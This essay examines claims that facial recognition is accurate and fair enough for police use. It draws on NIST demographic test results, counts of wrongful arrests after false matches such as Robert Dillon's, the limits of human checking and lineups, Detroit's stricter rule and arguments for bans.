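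Grother and colleagues also note that a search algorithm can use the database to reduce the gaps, which an algorithm that compares only two photos cannot do. If a face resembles an unusually large number of people, the search algorithm might lower all of that face's scores. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security announced that it ranked in the top tier for fairness in false matches in the same NIST test in which it led on accuracy. The company did not explain how, but its result suggests that a developer need not give up accuracy to treat groups evenly.

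An algorithm that is equally accurate for every group will still produce more false matches for whichever group has more photos in the database, and better lighting or training data would not change this.

### The trend since 2018

NIST has tested successive versions of many companies' software under the same conditions since 2018, so its results can be used to check whether the gaps are shrinking. The Federation of American Scientists identified the 12 companies behind the 20 best one-to-one algorithms in NIST's results as of March 2025 and studied the eight that had submitted at least four versions. For each, it tracked three ratios of false match rates: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and people over 65 to those aged 20 to 35.

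| Developer | Change in the three ratios over time |
|---|---|
| Toshiba, Idemia, ROC | All fell |
| SenseTime | Rose |
| The other four | Mixed |

The federation summarised each trend as a correlation with time, which measures how steadily a ratio moved but not how far. Cutting a ratio in equal steps from 20 to 19 would give the same correlation as cutting it from 20 to 2. Four versions are also very few for a correlation. Still, if technical progress closed these gaps by itself, SenseTime's ratios should not have risen while its software was among the most accurate in the world.

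Baker could reply that the ratios matter less as errors become rarer. The federation agrees that absolute gaps are shrinking as accuracy improves. But the gap in false matches doesn't shrink automatically, because the number of false matches depends on the threshold. In the table the federation used, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. At that setting, a better algorithm misses fewer people but makes about as many false matches as a worse one. An agency with a better algorithm can choose a stricter threshold to reduce false matches, or keep the old false match rate and find more suspects.

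"Small and getting smaller" is a fair description of missed matches in good photos. For false matches, it is true of only some companies' products. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that developers' main incentive in NIST's tests was to reduce missed matches overall, and that NIST planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates. Brendan Klare of ROC, one of the three companies that improved on every ratio, told the federation that NIST's evaluations had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups. NIST had begun its 2019 study partly in response to public claims that face recognition was biased, so the claims Baker considers harmful helped produce some of the progress he points to.

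## Does human checking keep false matches from doing harm?

Baker thinks people can catch the errors that facial recognition still makes, so his argument does not require the accuracy gaps to close completely. He is mostly right where software checks a traveller against a passport, but this defence is weaker for police searches. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after false matches, and in most of these cases someone had looked at the photos and confirmed the match.

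### Identity checks

Baker says that when the software fails to match a traveller to her passport, an officer compares her face with the photo and asks a few questions instead of turning her away. Baker finds this no more troubling than asking people to take off their glasses for the camera. Grother and colleagues partly agreed in their 2019 study, noting that people who fail this kind of check can usually correct the error by trying again.

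A second attempt helps most when a blink or a turned head caused the failure. If the camera under-exposes dark skin, the next photo will probably be just as bad, and officers will question the same travellers on every trip. That is an unfair nuisance, but much less serious than an arrest.

Baker also says that false matches in identity checks discriminate against nobody, since they only help identity thieves, but those thieves have victims. If an algorithm makes more false matches among East Asian women, a thief who looks roughly like a phone's owner has a better chance of unlocking an East Asian woman's phone than a white man's, though the chance may be tiny in both cases. Baker's safeguard doesn't catch these false matches, because the officer steps in only when the software reports a mismatch.

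### Counting the wrongful arrests

Baker wrote in February 2022 that there had been "very few such cases in real life". Three were public at the time, all arrests of Black men. Two other people on today's lists had already been arrested, but their cases became public years later. The dates below come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that ACLU lawyers filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man suing the police.

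| Person | Arrest | Case became public |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | February 2019 | December 2020 |
| Michael Oliver | July 2019 | July 2020 |
| Robert Williams | January 2020 | June 2020 |
| Kimberlee Williams | June 2021 | April 2026 |
| Christopher Gatlin | August 2021 | January 2025 |

Baker described the public record correctly, but it was missing at least two of five cases. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

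Published counts of wrongful arrests have risen quickly. In 2024 the ACLU counted at least seven, and the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine as of March 2026. A month later Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, listed 14 people by name, and in June the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15. The fifteenth appears to be Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida held for nearly three months.

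These totals conflict less than they seem to. The federation's nine is a minimum, and four of the 14 cases became public only between January and April 2026. The Post's eight also include Jason Vernau, whom the ACLU leaves out. The software recognised him correctly in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer.

A few other cases are missing from the ACLU's list or hard to match to it. Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr. has sued over an arrest in Houston, and Alain Vizcay Osorio over one in Kentucky. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes the arrest in Jacksonville of a 38-year-old man identified only as "Nick", who may be among the 15.

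Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because most police departments do not have to report their use of face recognition and few keep records of it. According to the Washington Post, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose it. The count would also miss any innocent person who accepts a plea deal.

The number of searches is also mostly unknown, which partly supports Baker's case. According to the federation, New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years they used it. Police around San Diego ran about 25,000 searches in 2018 alone. If the true national total of wrongful arrests were anywhere near 15, they would be very rare.

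Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, but Dillon, Kimberlee Williams and Angela Lipps are white. Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota and lost her home. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reported that she sued in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* suggests that more cases like these could weaken the argument that the technology is biased.

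The 15 arrests are weak evidence about the algorithms either way. An algorithm that makes ten times as many false matches among Black women as among white women will still sometimes misidentify a white woman. The make-up of the database also affects whom a search picks out, even when the algorithm's error rates are the same for every group. The federal tests are a much better guide to the algorithms.

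False matches can also harm people who are never arrested. The federation says the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot supposed shoplifters, mostly in non-white neighbourhoods. Acting on false matches, staff confronted customers, threw some out and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

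### What a "95 percent" match means

Baker says that the software "announces a match only if the algorithm assigns a high probability" to it, often 95 percent, and ignores weaker matches. Some systems do apply a strict threshold. Amazon recommended 99 percent for police work. *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), an article by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, says that Amazon used that setting for its own version of the ACLU's test on members of Congress. The company searched 850,000 images and reported no false matches. But police could ignore the recommendation, and politicians' photos are clearer than most crime footage.

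Investigative searches that use no threshold include weak matches in their results. They return a list of candidates, sometimes hundreds, and at most one is the culprit.

The chance that a match is right depends on how many people the software searched and whether the culprit was among them. A score comes from comparing two photos and can't account for either, so a score of 95 does not mean a 95 percent chance of being right. Suppose that strangers' photos score 93 or more once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search of 10,000 photos would produce such a score by accident about one time in ten, so a 93 would be fairly good evidence. Florida's statewide system held over 38.5 million images in 2022. A search of that database would produce about 385 accidental scores of 93 or more, so a 93 would be nearly worthless as evidence.

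The ACLU complaint gives Robert Dillon's side of how a facial recognition match led to his arrest. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A police officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen playing the surveillance video, and the pictures showed the man's face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search, apparently with these pictures, and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the software had returned, or their scores.

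The investigating officer phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had described the culprit as a regular customer. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county that day, the day before or the day after. The officer's warrant application included the 93 percent figure but mentioned none of this. A judge signed the warrant, a deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

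### An officer's own eyes

Baker suggests that an officer could "validate the algorithm's match using his or her own judgment, and eyesight." Police often do this already, sometimes as their only check on the match.

Washington Post reporters identified 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that had led to arrests, and 23 of those departments kept enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, usually against their own policies. A single case was enough to put a department among the 15, so the figures do not mean that two-thirds of the arrests lacked such evidence. The 23 were also not a random sample. But the practice clearly extends beyond a few careless departments.

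Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of those arrested pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor told the Post that he trusted officers to use common sense. Osorio is suing a detective from the same department, who arrested him over a bad cheque at a bank he had not visited that day. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

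Checking a search result by eye is hard because the software picks the closest faces from thousands or millions, so an innocent person it returns will often look very much like the culprit. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the software is often more accurate than people are, and that its mistakes come in difficult cases, where a person may be unable to correct them. The ACLU complaint puts the average error rate of professional face examiners at about 30 percent in simulated searches. That figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, but in Robert Williams's case a trained professional examiner mistakenly picked him out of hundreds of candidates and later explained under oath how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched those of a watch thief.

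People also tend to trust what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to accept a wrong match when the computer had placed it at the top of the list.

Kimberlee Williams's arrest is close to a direct test of Baker's protocol. According to Yu and Wessler, Maryland detectives compared her photo with the bank's picture of the suspect and thought the two women looked alike, but never checked whether Williams had been in Maryland.

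### Lineups

Baker also points out that police dealt with mistaken identity long before computers and have procedures for lineups and photo arrays. Those procedures work less well after a face search.

In an ordinary photo lineup, police already suspect someone because of other evidence, such as a tip or a stolen credit card. If that suspect is innocent, there is no particular reason for him to look more like the culprit than the other five people in the lineup do. But if the suspect came from a face search, the software selected him because he resembles the culprit. Police then choose the other five photos to resemble him, so those people will usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who remembers the culprit well may well pick the innocent man. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told the Post, "Of course they're going to pick him."

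According to the ACLU complaint, more than half of the 15 known cases involved a lineup of this kind. The restaurant manager who picked out Dillon wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Her identification added little evidence to the software's match, because both relied on the same resemblance.

Christopher Gatlin's lineup was bad even by ordinary standards. The victim, a security guard with a brain injury, told St. Louis officers that he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man, and a detective then coaxed him until he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge eventually threw out the identification, and the lead detective admitted in court that it was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

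Evidence that did not depend on the face would have cleared many of these people. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. In Parks's case, police had DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. Baker's broader proposal, a rule "requiring additional confirmation" before police rely on a match, is therefore good, as long as a second look at the same face does not count as confirmation.

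### Is the software to blame?

Defenders of the technology reply that these are failures of police work. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the software, if anything, works too well, since it finds people who really do look like the suspect. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers who treat candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist, told News4JAX that proper care over warrants can eliminate the problem (*Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO*, 2026).

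Much of this is true. Vernau's arrest involved no software error, and a competent detective would have ruled out Dillon in an afternoon. The argument also supports Baker's view that racial bias in the algorithm is not the main reason innocent people are jailed. But it is an awkward defence for Baker, because these writers excuse the algorithm by blaming people for not checking its matches properly, and he relies on those checks to make an imperfect algorithm safe.

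Most of the departments already had a rule about how to treat search results. Jacksonville Beach's policy describes them as "strictly investigative leads". News From The States reported that the sheriff whose office ran Dillon's search had once said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* argues that such warnings have failed. Some officers treat a search result as a positive identification anyway, and others follow it with a lineup that can compound the error.

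### Detroit's stricter rule

Detroit has tried both a warning and a stricter rule. In September 2019 its police department adopted a policy with a warning, in capital letters, not to treat a search result as a positive identification. Its officers wrongly arrested Robert Williams four months later and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in 2023. Both times they had followed the search with a photo lineup.

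Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must find independent evidence, beyond a match followed by a lineup, before they seek a warrant. Indiana has since passed a similar law.

The courts might not have imposed this rule. In September 2025 a federal judge called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer who prepared the warrant, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer had a match and a witness who agreed with it, the combination Detroit now forbids.

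The results so far are encouraging but limited. Detroit police made three of the 15 known wrongful arrests, all between July 2019 and February 2023. But searches there have fallen by 91 percent since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes*. At the old error rate, so few searches would lead to only about 0.3 wrongful arrests over a similar period, so there would probably be none even if officers investigated no more carefully than before. Some recent wrongful arrests may also not be public yet, since Kimberlee Williams's case took nearly five years to become known. The stricter rule may still have spared innocent people, partly by making officers search less.

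### The case for bans

The ACLU thinks rules like Detroit's are better than warnings, but it wants cities and states to ban police from using facial recognition. It argues that police have repeatedly proved "unable or unwilling" to investigate matches properly and that a ban is the surest remedy. More than 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have adopted one. The ACLU admits that it does not know whether the warnings fail because of poor training, pressure to close cases, racism or trust in computers, but a ban would work whatever the reason.

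It would also give up the arrests and rescues that face recognition makes possible. The federation reports that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Police misuse older methods too. The Post cites 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, far more than the known wrongful arrests from face recognition, yet few people want to ban eyewitness testimony. But a witness can usually accuse only someone who was nearby or whom police already suspected, while a face recognition search can match anyone whose photo is in the database, which in Florida includes people with driving licences. Dillon became a suspect this way in a city he had never visited.

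The federation wants clear standards for how officers use and interpret results, and restrictions where the likely harm outweighs the benefit. Baker could accept most of this, since he already favours protocols.

Baker would agree less with the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. EPIC considers police face recognition too dangerous to become widespread "even with regulations in place", because a government could use it to watch everybody. Greater accuracy would make that danger worse, so EPIC's objection would stand even if every accuracy gap closed. None of these critics mentions Baker, and a direct rebuttal of his essay is hard to find. They are responding to a position he shares with many police departments and companies.
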